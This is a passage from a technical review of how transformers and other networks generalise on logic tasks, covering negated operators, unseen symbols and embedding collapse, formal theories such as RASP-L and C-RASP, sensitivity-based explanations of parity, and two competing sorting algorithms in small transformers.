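| NOT before OR | 18% | 15% | 22% | 25% |
| NOT before AND | 35% | 69% | 84% | 70% |
| NOT before XOR | 25% | 59% | 61% | 71% |
| NOT before the variable b | 98% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
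| AND with a negated first argument | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| AND with an XOR as argument | 97% | 89% | 76% | 92% |
| IFF with a negated argument | 98% | 85% | 89% | 96% |

The plain transformer handled four of the seven combinations omitted from training almost perfectly, but failed on all three in which NOT precedes an operator. A shortage of data does not explain the failures, because all three occurred with full-sized training sets, while three of the four successes occurred with reduced ones. Omitting a combination also did not impair the operators in general, since accuracy on formulas without that combination stayed about the same.

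The other three networks did much better on negated AND and negated XOR, but none of them solved negated OR. The task was to find an assignment that makes the formula true. For NOT (a OR b), the tree transformer output a = 1, b = 0. For NOT (e OR c), the graph network output c = 1. The LSTM output e = 0, which is not enough because c could still be true.

Part of the difference between the three negated operators comes from how easy each is to satisfy by guessing. Of the four assignments to a and b, three satisfy NOT (a AND b), two satisfy NOT (a XOR b), and one satisfies NOT (a OR b). So the graph network's 84% on negated AND is weaker evidence of a general NOT than 84% on negated OR would be. Guessing also helps on the ordinary random formulas, where the plain transformer solved 42% of those with a negated OR, instead of 18%.

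### Whether the networks ignore NOT

The plain transformer answered NOT (e AND b) with b = 1, e = 1, as it would if it had skipped the unfamiliar NOT and solved e AND b. To see how common this was, Langedijk and colleagues deleted the NOT from each test formula and ran the network again. They counted the NOT as ignored if the original answer was wrong and the deletion didn't change it.

| Omitted combination | Plain transformer | Tree transformer | Graph network | LSTM |
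|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT before OR | 49% | 53% | 45% | 19% |
| NOT before AND | 52% | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| NOT before XOR | 64% | 29% | 28% | 14% |

Ignoring NOT therefore accounts for most of the plain transformer's errors, but not most of the LSTM's errors on negated OR. In 56% of those formulas, deleting NOT changed the LSTM's answer, even though its original answer would also have satisfied the formula without NOT. The researchers say the network may be ignoring NOT in these cases too. That is weak evidence, because any complete assignment that makes NOT (a OR b) false also makes a OR b true. Since the answer changed, NOT had some effect on the LSTM, though not the right one.

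The researchers also considered whether the networks were moving NOT from in front of the operator to behind it, but found that ignoring NOT explained the errors better. They conclude that the plain transformer has to learn a separate negation for each operator. This fits the results, but the evidence comes only from the networks' outputs, and the networks had fewer than two million weights. The data contained only four two-input operators, so a network trained without NOT before OR saw NOT in front of just three others.

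### Longer formulas

Langedijk and colleagues also gave the networks trained on all combinations formulas longer than any in training.

| Network | Familiar lengths | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 94% | 66% |
| Tree transformer | 91% | 77% |
| Graph network | 87% | 72% |
| LSTM | 90% | 75% |

The plain transformer was the best of the four on familiar lengths and the worst on longer formulas. The longer formulas have at least as many correct answers, so the drop is not due to guessing becoming harder. Their shape may explain some of the drop, because the researchers did not rebalance this test set, and a plain transformer trained on the original, lopsided data scored 74% on it. These scores also do not separate the effect of length from that of deeper nesting.

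### Symbols that never occurred in training

The networks saw the variable b often in training, but never after NOT. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case of symbols that never occur in training.

Each problem consists of rules, facts and a question. Suppose the rules are "If A and B then C" and "If B then A", the only fact is B, and the question is whether C is true. The transformer has to write out its reasoning before it answers. It derives A from B and the second rule, then C from A, B and the first rule, so the answer is yes. If no rule yields anything new and the queried symbol is still unproven, the answer is no.

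The researchers trained ten-layer transformers with 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols, each a single token, and kept another 100 tokens for testing. One test replaced only the queried symbol with an unseen token, and another replaced every symbol in the problem. All versions did well on problems with familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed both tests.

The first reason is that training teaches a transformer not to write tokens that are never the right next token. In one test problem, the transformer was given the fact "enchanting" and the rule "If enchanting then U", where U stands for an unseen token, and had to decide whether U was true. It copied the rule into its reasoning as "If enchanting then perfect", derived "perfect", and answered no. In other cases it left the unseen token out of its list of facts. In most of its errors, it answered no when the right answer was yes.

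In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues had already proved that transformers can generalise to unseen symbols when they only have to choose between two fixed labels, though this takes very large amounts of training data. The transformers failed when the output depended on the symbols themselves. Lazić and colleagues' questions have yes-or-no answers, but the written reasoning requires the transformer to reproduce the symbols.

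### How unseen symbols become indistinguishable

The second reason matters only when a problem contains several unseen symbols. A transformer has an output vector for each token, and scores a possible next token by multiplying that token's vector with the final layer's activity. Lazić and colleagues found that the output vectors of unseen tokens become almost identical during training. Their transformers, like many language models, use the same vectors for input and output, so the unseen tokens also become hard to tell apart in the input. For example, the input vectors for "If U₁ then U₂" become almost the same as those for "If U₁ then U₁".

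They proved that this happens under certain conditions. Consider two tokens that are never the right output. Let η be the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, r the greatest possible length of the final activity vector, and p the highest probability the network gives to either token on any training example. After one step of gradient descent,

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance

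Weight decay shrinks both vectors and therefore the difference between them, while r²p limits how strongly the examples can push them apart. As the network learns that neither token is ever right, p approaches 0, and once r²p is smaller than λ, the vectors move closer at every step. For example, if η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and r²p = 0.001, each step multiplies the distance by at most 0.9991, so after 10,000 steps it is at most about 1/8,000 of what it was.

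The proof covers ordinary gradient descent with weight decay. The researchers trained their transformers with AdamW instead, and unseen tokens became similar even without weight decay, so the proof does not fully explain why this happens.

### Copying, freezing and resetting

Lazić and colleagues tested remedies for both problems. To help the model write unseen symbols, they added copy attention, a modified version of a proposal by Boix-Adserà and colleagues. Copy attention uses extra attention heads that add the original vectors of earlier tokens directly to the final layer's output. When one of these heads attends to a token, the model becomes more likely to output that token next, even if it never occurred in training.

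To keep the symbols distinct, they either froze all token vectors at their random starting values or reset them to new random values every 100 steps, a technique called active forgetting. Resetting also prevents the rest of the network from relying on any symbol's particular vector.

| Token vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails on unseen symbols | Handles one unseen symbol after training on many symbols; fails when all are unseen |
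| Frozen | Handles unseen symbols | Does so with higher accuracy, or after training on fewer symbols |
| Reset throughout training | Handles unseen symbols after training on enough of them | Handles unseen symbols |
| Reset only in the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Loses the ability once resetting stops | Handles unseen symbols, except after training on only 150 |

With copy attention and ordinary training, the transformers trained on 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols all learned to copy a single unseen symbol, but only the one with 9,600 kept this ability to the end. A larger training vocabulary also favoured computation with abstract roles in experiments by Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*

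Collapse does not fully explain the results of combining copy attention with early resetting. After resetting stopped, the vectors of unseen tokens became similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), yet the transformer could still distinguish them. Freezing only the symbols' vectors worked less well than freezing those of all tokens, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

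In ordinary language, where learned word vectors carry useful information, small transformers with frozen vectors predicted web text considerably worse than those with trainable ones. For formal languages, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, proposed a compromise in which operators keep ordinary learned vectors. All variables share one learned part, which marks them as variables, and each also has a random part, redrawn throughout training, to distinguish it from the others. A new variable then needs only a new random part. On several tasks, including finding satisfying assignments for propositional formulas, this method generalised better to unseen variables than training with randomly renamed variables.

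Collapse also occurs in at least one widely used family of models, Google's Gemma 3, which reserves 99 unused tokens. In the smallest model, with about a billion weights, the average cosine similarity was 0.78 between unused tokens and 0.09 between ordinary ones. In the largest, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on their logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps if the symbols were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps if they were unused tokens.

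Most names that are new to a language model consist of several familiar tokens, so collapse does not affect them. In a smaller experiment with such names, transformers generalised well to new names of familiar lengths but did worse when names were even one token longer than any in training. Transformers trained on names of up to two or three tokens tended to cut longer names short.

### General over variables, general over operators

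In prefix notation, negating b and negating OR are the same kind of test, since in both a familiar token follows NOT for the first time. The plain transformer scored 98% on negated b and 18% on negated OR. A likely reason is that NOT affects every variable in the same way but affects each operator differently. NOT b requires b to be 0, just as NOT a requires a to be 0, so whatever the network learned about negating the other four variables applies to b. NOT (A OR B) is true when both arguments are false, NOT (A AND B) when at least one is false, and NOT (A XOR B) when the two are equal. A network could learn each of these cases separately and have nothing to apply to the next operator.

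Lazić and colleagues' successes also involve generalizing to new variables. Their test problems used the same "if", "then" and "and" as the training problems and contained no NOT, so a transformer that solved them with entirely new symbols had learned a rule of inference that applies across symbols. They did not test whether it could combine its operators in new ways.

How well a network applies operators in new combinations may depend partly on whether it writes down intermediate results. Langedijk and colleagues' networks had to output the assignment straight away. In the operator-pair experiment from the previous section (Gray, 2026, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*), transformers did much better on pairs omitted from training when they wrote out each step. For NOT (a OR b), a network could first write that a OR b must be 0. This step would be the same for every negated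 operator, and the network would then only need to find values that make a OR b false. Training without negated OR still offers some practice at this, because b OR c may be false in a formula such as a XOR (b OR c).

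## Which operations carry over to longer inputs?

Langedijk and colleagues' networks did worse on longer formulas, but those formulas were probably also more deeply nested. Researchers can test the effect of length alone by using rows of bits. They most often test AND, parity and majority, which is 1 if at least half of the bits are 1. Transformers can correctly apply AND and majority to rows several times longer than those in training. They usually fail to do this with parity, and often don't learn it even at the training length.

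### What changes when the input grows

If a transformer trains on rows of up to 20 bits and then receives a row of 40, positions 21 to 40 may have the untrained encodings described earlier. Researchers can avoid this by placing short training examples at random points in a longer window, so that training adjusts the encoding of every position. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) used this method, but its transformers still failed to compute parity on longer inputs, so untrained encodings are only part of the difficulty.

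Attention also spreads over more tokens in longer inputs. An attention head's weights across positions add up to 1, so a head that attends equally to 20 bits gives each one a weight of 1/20. Changing one bit then moves the head's average by 0.05, compared with 0.025 for 40 bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites a more general limit from earlier work. In transformers without layer normalisation (a step that rescales the activity at each position), changing one bit alters the output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the input length.

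Totals can leave the trained range too. A row of 20 bits has at most 20 ones, while a row of 40 may have 33. A network can avoid large totals by using the share of ones, which always lies between 0 and 1. Comparing the share with 0.5 is enough to compute majority, but the share alone doesn't determine parity. Both 11 ones among 20 bits and 22 ones among 40 give a share of 0.55, but 11 is odd and 22 is even.

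### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks would carry over. They wrote tasks as programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of the programming language RASP, whose operations match what a transformer can do. Each line of a program either applies a function to every token separately or lets every token gather information from earlier ones. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also allows only small whole numbers and very limited arithmetic on positions, so a program can compare two positions or step to the next one but cannot calculate where the middle of the input is.

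According to the conjecture, a transformer that has learned its training data almost perfectly is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold: a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

Zhou and colleagues compared four tasks that have short programs with three that do not. Models generalised well on all four tasks with short programs, which were counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a row of distinct tokens. For example, models trained to write out up to 50 numbers could write out 100 almost perfectly. The other three tasks were parity, addition and copying rows with repeated tokens. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five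 tokens longer than any in training.

They then changed the format of the two arithmetic tasks so that shorter programs could solve them. For addition, they put a letter before each digit to mark its place and wrote the answer backwards. The problem 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9". With the last digit first, each new digit depends only on one pair of digits and the previous carry. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry that passes through the whole number, as in 381 + 619 = 1000.

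With the reversed format, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through every digit. Models that used place letters with the usual digit order failed on these long carries, but began to succeed when the researchers changed the training data to include carries of every length.

For parity, the researchers had the model write down a running result. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the input and output were "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c − d +". The model lists the place of each 1 and switches between + for even and − for odd. This is the chain of two-bit XORs described earlier, with the written text supplying one step at a time. (Looped transformers supply extra steps by reusing their layers.) Some models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect on 50 bits, as were all models trained on up to 40 bits. However, written steps reduced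 accuracy on finding the most frequent token, because the format the researchers tried needed a more complicated program than the answer alone.

One experiment compared the conjecture with the lowest-degree tendency described by Abbe and colleagues. The task was to compute the AND of 20 bits, and the last five bits were always 1 in training. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits these data ignores the last five bits, but the transformer scored 100% on rows where a 0 could occur only among those five. A one-line RASP-L program computes AND by searching the whole row for a 0, and skipping the last five positions would take extra code. Ordinary feedforward networks did not generalize this way. They have separate weights for each bit and so face the problem that Marcus described.

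The conjecture remained informal. Zhou and colleagues could not predict how far a model would generalise on a given task. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no short program.

### Counting with C-RASP

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is precise enough for such proofs. Its basic step counts the positions, up to and including the current one, where some condition holds. Programs can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the resulting truth values with AND and NOT. Majority takes three lines:

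ones(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where the bit is 1

zeros(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where the bit is 0

majority(i) = [zeros(i) ≤ ones(i)]

For the row 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the program runs as follows, and its value at the last position is the answer.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
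| majority | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A transformer can run this program without representing large numbers. A head that attends equally to all positions so far computes the fractions ones(i)/i and zeros(i)/i, and comparing these gives the same result as comparing the counts. AND and OR are even simpler, since AND is true if zeros(i) is 0 and OR is true if ones(i) is at least 1.

C-RASP has no operation for the remainder after dividing by 2, and comparisons cannot replace it. For a fixed length n, an input with s ones has n − s zeros, so any comparison between sums of these two counts reduces to whether some multiple of s is at most some fixed number. The result changes at most once as s rises from 0 to n. A program with k comparisons can therefore change its output at most k times, while parity changes n times. The program fails once n exceeds k, much like the earlier ReLU networks for parity.

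This argument covers only programs that count zeros and ones directly. Other programs can count positions that meet a more complicated condition, such as having more ones than zeros so far. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that none of these programs computes parity at every length either. The result holds even if a program can also tell whether each position is odd or even. This lets it decide whether a row's length is even, but not whether the number of ones is even, since ones can appear anywhere.

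They also proved a positive result about an idealised learner. The learner is given the right output for every input up to half its maximum length, and picks a transformer that fits them all and is nearly as simple as possible. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then once the maximum length is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to that length. The proof does not establish how large the maximum has to be, and it does not cover gradient descent, which trains on only some of the inputs and does not use the same measure of simplicity.

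In experiments, C-RASP predicted well which tasks ordinarily trained transformers could generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They chose each model's settings by its performance on lengths up to 100, so only the longest inputs were used for neither training nor choosing settings. On 17 simple formal languages, transformers generalised on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four, including parity, that provably have none. Addition and copying arbitrary strings also have no C-RASP program, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results.

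### Average sensitivity

C-RASP describes which tasks have a suitable program, but transformers can have trouble with parity even when test and training inputs have the same length. Hahn and Rofin attribute this to parity's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that flip the output, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n.

For parity, flipping any of the n bits reverses the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For the majority of three bits, the inputs 000 and 111 have a sensitivity of 0 and the other six have a sensitivity of 2, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5.

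| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | 101 bits | Growth with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.75 | almost 0 | shrinks towards 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | constant |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 8 | proportional to √n |
| Parity | 3 | 101 | equal to n |

A transformer that computes parity must reverse its output whenever one bit changes. Attention shrinks that bit's effect as the input gets longer, so a later part of the network has to magnify it. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalisation, which divides the activations at a position by their spread and so enlarges small differences when the spread is tiny. Hahn and Rofin proved that for parity, the weights or the magnification from layer normalisation must grow with input length. For majority, their bound does not require such growth on average.

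Magnification also increases the effect of small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin consider shifting all the weights of a trained transformer, except its positional encodings, slightly in a random direction. If the transformer computes parity, even the smallest shift changes its outputs substantially when the inputs are long enough. With outputs written as +1 and −1, the average squared change is at least about 1 for a sufficiently wide transformer. For majority, the same lower bound falls to 0.

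Each weight setting that computes parity is therefore surrounded by settings that compute something else, so gradient descent is unlikely to reach one. When the researchers trained transformers on rows of increasing length, the error rose more steeply around the solutions for parity as the rows got longer, but not around those for majority. Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty because each step depends on only a few tokens. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM also learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer rows. The difficulty therefore comes from how transformers combine bits, not from XOR being unusually hard for neural networks.

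Transformers can fail on longer inputs even when an operation has low sensitivity. In one of the four languages on which Huang and colleagues' transformers failed, strings consist of the letters a, b and e, and the network has to track whether the last letter other than e was b. The answer for a random string usually depends on just the last few letters, but the transformers did not learn to track it reliably in longer strings.

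### Seven theories and one set of tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of C-RASP, sensitivity and five other theories on 19 tasks. To test longer inputs, the researchers trained small transformers on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 configurations of each task, combining three model sizes with nine positional encodings, and trained five models per configuration. A task counted as easy if at least one of these 135 models stayed above 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at every size tested. This standard is generous, so failing it is stronger evidence than passing it.

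| Theory | What it assumes | Majority | Parity | Correct predictions for longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head selects exactly one earlier token | hard | hard | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | hard | hard | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with added gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | easy | easy | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Attention counts earlier positions | easy | hard | 13 of 16 |
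| MPC | Many processors exchange limited messages in a few rounds | easy | easy | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Limited information passes from the start of the input to the end | hard | easy | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | A task is hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | easy | hard | 5 of 6 |

In the experiments, majority was easy and parity was hard. Only C-RASP and sensitivity predicted both results. Sensitivity makes fewer predictions than C-RASP because it applies only to functions of random bits.

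The transformers failed to learn parity at every size, including eight bits. There are only 256 possible eight-bit rows, so each appeared an average of 256 times in the largest training set, which had 65,536 examples. Yet the transformers got only 49.7–59.1% of their training examples right. A proof that some kind of transformer cannot compute parity at every length would not explain this failure, because a network of this size could store the answers for all 256 rows. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is learning, as Hahn and Rofin had argued. Each model trained for only 2,048 steps, so longer training might still solve the eight-bit case.

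The transformers could learn XOR when it combined only two or three bits at fixed positions, which they had to discover from the examples. Some models learned this and still computed it correctly on longer inputs, but when the training inputs had 64 or more bits, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each size. In another task, the input specified the positions. This is closer to a reusable gate, since the network has to apply XOR to whichever bits the input selects. The transformers did not learn this task, even though they could retrieve a single specified item at every size and compute the AND or OR of two or three specified bits on shorter inputs.

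C-RASP's most informative wrong prediction was about retrieval. In the simplest version of the task, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol that followed it. C-RASP cannot express this because its attention weights do not depend on what the tokens contain. But transformers learned it, and in 5 of the 27 configurations at least one model succeeded at size 256. Chaining two such lookups worked only at size 8 in the experiments without longer inputs, and chaining three never worked.

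Across all seven theories, 27 of the 34 predictions that a task would be hard on longer inputs were right, compared with 33 of the 68 that it would be easy. Part of this gap reflects the choice of tasks, since 10 of the 16 turned out to be hard. But predictions that a task is easy also have a different basis. They often rest on hand-constructed weights that training may never produce. In other cases, the theory merely fails to rule the task out.

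### Positional encodings and pretrained models

None of the positional encodings worked for every task. Encodings based on the distance between tokens succeeded at the simple lookup. Fixed sine and cosine encodings succeeded at retrieving an item by its position, as long as the named positions stayed within the first 20. For checking whether brackets balance, the only model that reached size 256 had a marker at the start of the input but no positional encoding. A C-RASP program solves this task without using positions, by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets so far.

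Such differences may also explain why two results appear to conflict. Huang and colleagues' transformers did not generalise when they had to remember the last letter other than "e", but the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained could find the most recent occurrence of a symbol. Both tasks require a preference for recent tokens. Huang and colleagues used either no positional encoding or a separate one for each position, while Altabaa and colleagues succeeded with encodings of the distance between tokens, which make it easier to favour nearby ones.

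Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, the newest being GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026. Each prompt described the task and contained three solved examples. Without written reasoning, the models were reliable up to size 128 on only two tasks: AND over all bits, and checking whether a list contained a particular connection. They failed on majority, which small transformers had learned easily. Small transformers had failed to learn the list task when training graded only their final answer. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because a pretrained model has to recognise the task from a prompt and receives no training on it.

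When it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-5, one of the five models, solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were addition, the bracket tasks and one retrieval task. This does not contradict the theories, which concern a single pass through the network, and it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that written steps make parity learnable.

### How long the training inputs must be

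Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some finite training length is enough but does not give that length. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) calculate it for several families of rules in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. They assume that the learner sees every string up to a certain length with its correct answer, then picks the simplest rule in the family that fits.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. If it has c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify it. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so strings of up to two bits are enough. The string 11 is needed because an automaton for OR would fit all the others. A learner that considers automata in order of size can identify parity from these strings, while transformers struggle to learn it at eight bits, so the required length depends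 on the learner as well as the operation.

For C-RASP programs with one layer of counting, the sufficient length grows at most as the square of T, where T measures the size of the numbers in the program. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, it grows at most as a power of T whose exponent increases with the number of attention heads.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, worked with idealised transformers instead of programs. Their proofs replace a long input with a shorter one that produces nearly the same internal activity. If a one-layer transformer responds only to the proportions of different tokens, for example, 600 ones among 1,000 bits have the same effect as 6 among 10. Two transformers that agree on all short inputs must then nearly agree on long ones. For one layer, a sufficient training length is of the order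 of the larger of these two quantities:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of numerical precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L is a measure of the size of the weights. Δ is the period after which positional encodings repeat, S is the number of different tokens, τ is the distance over which relative position matters, and ε is the allowed error. Halving ε quadruples the second quantity, and doubling S multiplies it by 64.

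These are worst-case bounds, so real tasks may need much shorter inputs. In experiments with one- and two-layer transformers, the error levelled off as inputs got longer. Longer training inputs lowered this level, while more complex tasks raised it, as the theory suggested.

No such formula exists for transformers in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate from a program's size how long the training inputs must be to ensure generalization to longer ones. The same holds for transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention, because they can compute exactly what C-RASP programs can.

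The proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and none otherwise. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length, testing every string up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution. But no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, so no general method can find a sufficient length, even though a finite one exists for programs of any given size.

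This is consistent with the earlier bounds because they cover narrower classes. The two-layer programs in Chen and colleagues' bound cannot use constants in comparisons, such as the four in "at most four more opening than closing brackets". Izzo and colleagues limit how abruptly the feedforward parts of their transformers can respond to a small change in input, but the usual translation of C-RASP programs into transformers seems to need abrupt responses.

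If a transformer also rounds numbers inside attention, a bound on the training length needed does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Yang and colleagues proved that exponential length is necessary in the worst case. For example, a transformer with p bits of precision can detect whether a row contains at least 2ᵖ ones. For p = 10, this rule gives the same answer as "always false" on every row shorter than 1,024 bits, so training on those rows cannot distinguish the two rules. These transformers can count only up to a fixed limit, so the bound does not apply to majority at unlimited lengths.

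All these results assume complete data up to the training length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) relaxes that assumption with bounds that depend on both the number and length of training examples.

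## Why do equally accurate networks differ on longer inputs?

Theories such as C-RASP predict which tasks transformers can carry over to longer inputs. But even on a suitable task, two transformers with the same design and training data can differ in how well they do this. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of one fixed length. The transformers learned to do this perfectly, but only some could sort longer lists.

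Sorting repeats one simple rule, much as parity repeats XOR, although sorting is not a logical operation. The rule is to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. Given 41, 7, 30 and a separator, the transformer writes 7, then 30, then 41.

Each list contained K different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, and K was 16 in most experiments. The transformers had two layers, with one attention head in each, and no positional encoding. They saw the same training examples in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

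### Two ways to sort

These transformers had two attention layers, although one is enough to sort a list. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the first layer, none of the transformers could sort properly. When they removed only the second, some transformers still sorted every list and the others sorted almost none. They call the transformers that still worked single-stage and the others two-stage. Only the two-stage transformers could sort longer lists.

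In a single-stage transformer, attention gathers the next number and a few slightly larger ones. If the current number is 30 and the list also contains 34, 37 and 41, most of the attention usually goes to 34 and some to 37 and 41. The output is sometimes right even when the wrong number gets the most attention. The researchers therefore suspect that attention only collects candidates and the feedforward blocks then pick the right one.

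In a two-stage transformer, the attention layers divide the work according to the gap, which is the difference between the current number and the next larger one. The first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second mostly handles large ones. Three observations support this:

- As the gap grows, the first layer attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and to numbers already written, which cannot be the answer.
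- Without the second attention layer, most two-stage transformers still find the next number when the gap is 1, although they fail on whole lists. A minority fail at gap 1 too.
- Forcing a layer to attend to a wrong number changes the answer at some gaps and not at others.

For the forced-attention test, the researchers used 23 two-stage transformers trained with K = 32 and N = 512. They counted how often the output became the wrong number they had chosen. The first layer's result can reach the output directly or through the second attention layer, and they altered only the direct route. At gap 1, forcing either layer could change the answer, but how often it did varied widely between transformers. At gap 20, forcing the first layer almost never worked, while forcing the second nearly always did.

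### A hint from the first layer

At medium gaps, the first layer's attention also seems to narrow the second layer's search. Suppose the current number is 250 and the next is 263, but the first layer attends to 290. The second layer can still find 263 if it searches only between 250 and 290, because 290 serves as an upper bound and doesn't have to be the correct number. At typical gaps, the first layer attends most to the correct number about 86% of the time and the second layer about 99.5%.

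To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's attention usually peaked between 250 and the forced number. The peak rose as the forced number rose, then levelled off at around 300. When they split the first layer's attention among several numbers, the peak mostly followed the smallest, as sorting requires.

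The pattern did not hold when the forced number was very close to 250. In very long lists the next number is always close, so the hint probably helps most with lists of intermediate length.

Two-stage transformers also select from fewer candidate numbers. At the training length, each of their attention layers gave noticeable weight to about 1.5 numbers, while the first layer of a single-stage transformer gave it to 3.6. On lists eight times as long, the first layer averaged 3.1 such numbers in two-stage transformers and 8.7 in single-stage ones.

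### Why length exposes the difference

The numbers always come from the same range, so longer lists are more crowded. The chance that a given gap equals 1 can be found by counting. There are C(N, K) ways to choose K numbers from N. If two particular neighbours in the sorted list differ by 1, we can delete the larger one and lower every number above it by 1. This leaves K − 1 numbers from a range of N − 1, and the step can be reversed, so

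P(gap = 1) = C(N − 1, K − 1) / C(N, K) = K/N

The same argument gives the chance that five neighbours in a row are consecutive numbers, such as 71, 72, 73, 74, 75. For N = 512:

| List length K | Mean gap | A given gap is 1 | Five given neighbours are consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15.5 | 6.25% | 0.0013% |
| 128 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.38% |
| 256 | 2.0 | 50% | 6.2% |
| 512 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A list of 32 numbers contains about two gaps of 1 on average, so a transformer that sorts such lists perfectly must handle an isolated gap of 1. Training lists hardly ever contain a long run of consecutive numbers, so a solution that fails on such runs can have almost perfect accuracy at the training length and still fail on long lists.

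Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed that crowding alone causes errors by testing runs of consecutive numbers without lengthening the lists. When the whole list was consecutive, single-stage transformers trained on lists of 32 got only 89% of the numbers right, while two-stage ones made no errors. Such a list has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹ in training. Longer lists also spread attention over more tokens, which may add to the failures.

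The evidence that the division of labour causes success on longer lists is less direct. Among two-stage transformers trained on lists of four numbers, success on lists of 256 varied widely. Those whose first layer attended more to the list at gap 1 did better (r = 0.77), but this is only a correlation.

Results with more attention heads complicate the explanation. Single-stage transformers with two heads per layer could also sort longer lists. So could transformers with a single layer and two heads, but not those with one layer and one head. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so neither can use a hint from the other. The hint is therefore not necessary for sorting longer lists. The single-stage transformers with one head per layer may have needed a second attention pattern rather than a second stage.

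### How the starting weights decide

Small changes to the scale of the starting weights determined which algorithm the transformers learned. When the researchers drew these weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 transformers became two-stage. All of them became two-stage when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead.

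A likely reason is that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and so learns sooner. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, little error remains to train the second. But steering did not always give the best result. Some transformers whose second layer started with larger weights relied on that layer too heavily, divided the work between layers less clearly and did worse on longer lists.

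Harder tasks also produced more two-stage transformers. Nearly all transformers were single-stage with numbers from 1 to 64, but most were two-stage with numbers from 1 to 512. Longer token vectors had the opposite effect. With N = 256, all transformers were two-stage when each vector had 32 entries, and none were when it had 80. Transformers seem to use the second layer when one attention layer can't easily distinguish the numbers.

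Four-layer transformers gave similar results. When all layers started at the same scale, none of the 50 networks relied on the first attention layer alone. Starting the later layers at a smaller scale produced 14 networks that did. These 14 failed on longer lists, while the networks that used two or more layers succeeded.

### Finding the minimum and giving change

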